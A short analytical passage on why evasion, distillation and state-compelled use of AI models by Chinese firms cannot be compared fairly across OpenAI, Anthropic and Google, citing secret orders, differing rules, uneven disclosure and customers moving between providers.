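None of this shows which provider has had fewer compelled customers. The public accounts of these disputes include no case of a state forcing an API customer to hand over outputs or use its access on the state's behalf. Ant's employees and ByteDance's engineers seem to have wanted a good programming tool. Since orders can be secret, OpenAI could supply 100 companies like firm A while Anthropic refused all 100, and both providers might never hear of a case.

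Reporters and providers can observe evasion and distillation, but even these can't be compared fairly across the three companies. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary breaks Anthropic's rules by using Claude but would be an ordinary customer of OpenAI, so the provider with the strictest rule will appear to have the most violations. Anthropic has also published more about its investigations than the other two, and the programmers who expensed Claude might not have gone to the same trouble for a weaker model.

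The companies also move between providers, as in the reported shift to Google's Gemini 4 models. A fall in suspicious traffic at Anthropic could therefore mean that its measures worked, that the companies had moved to Google, or both.
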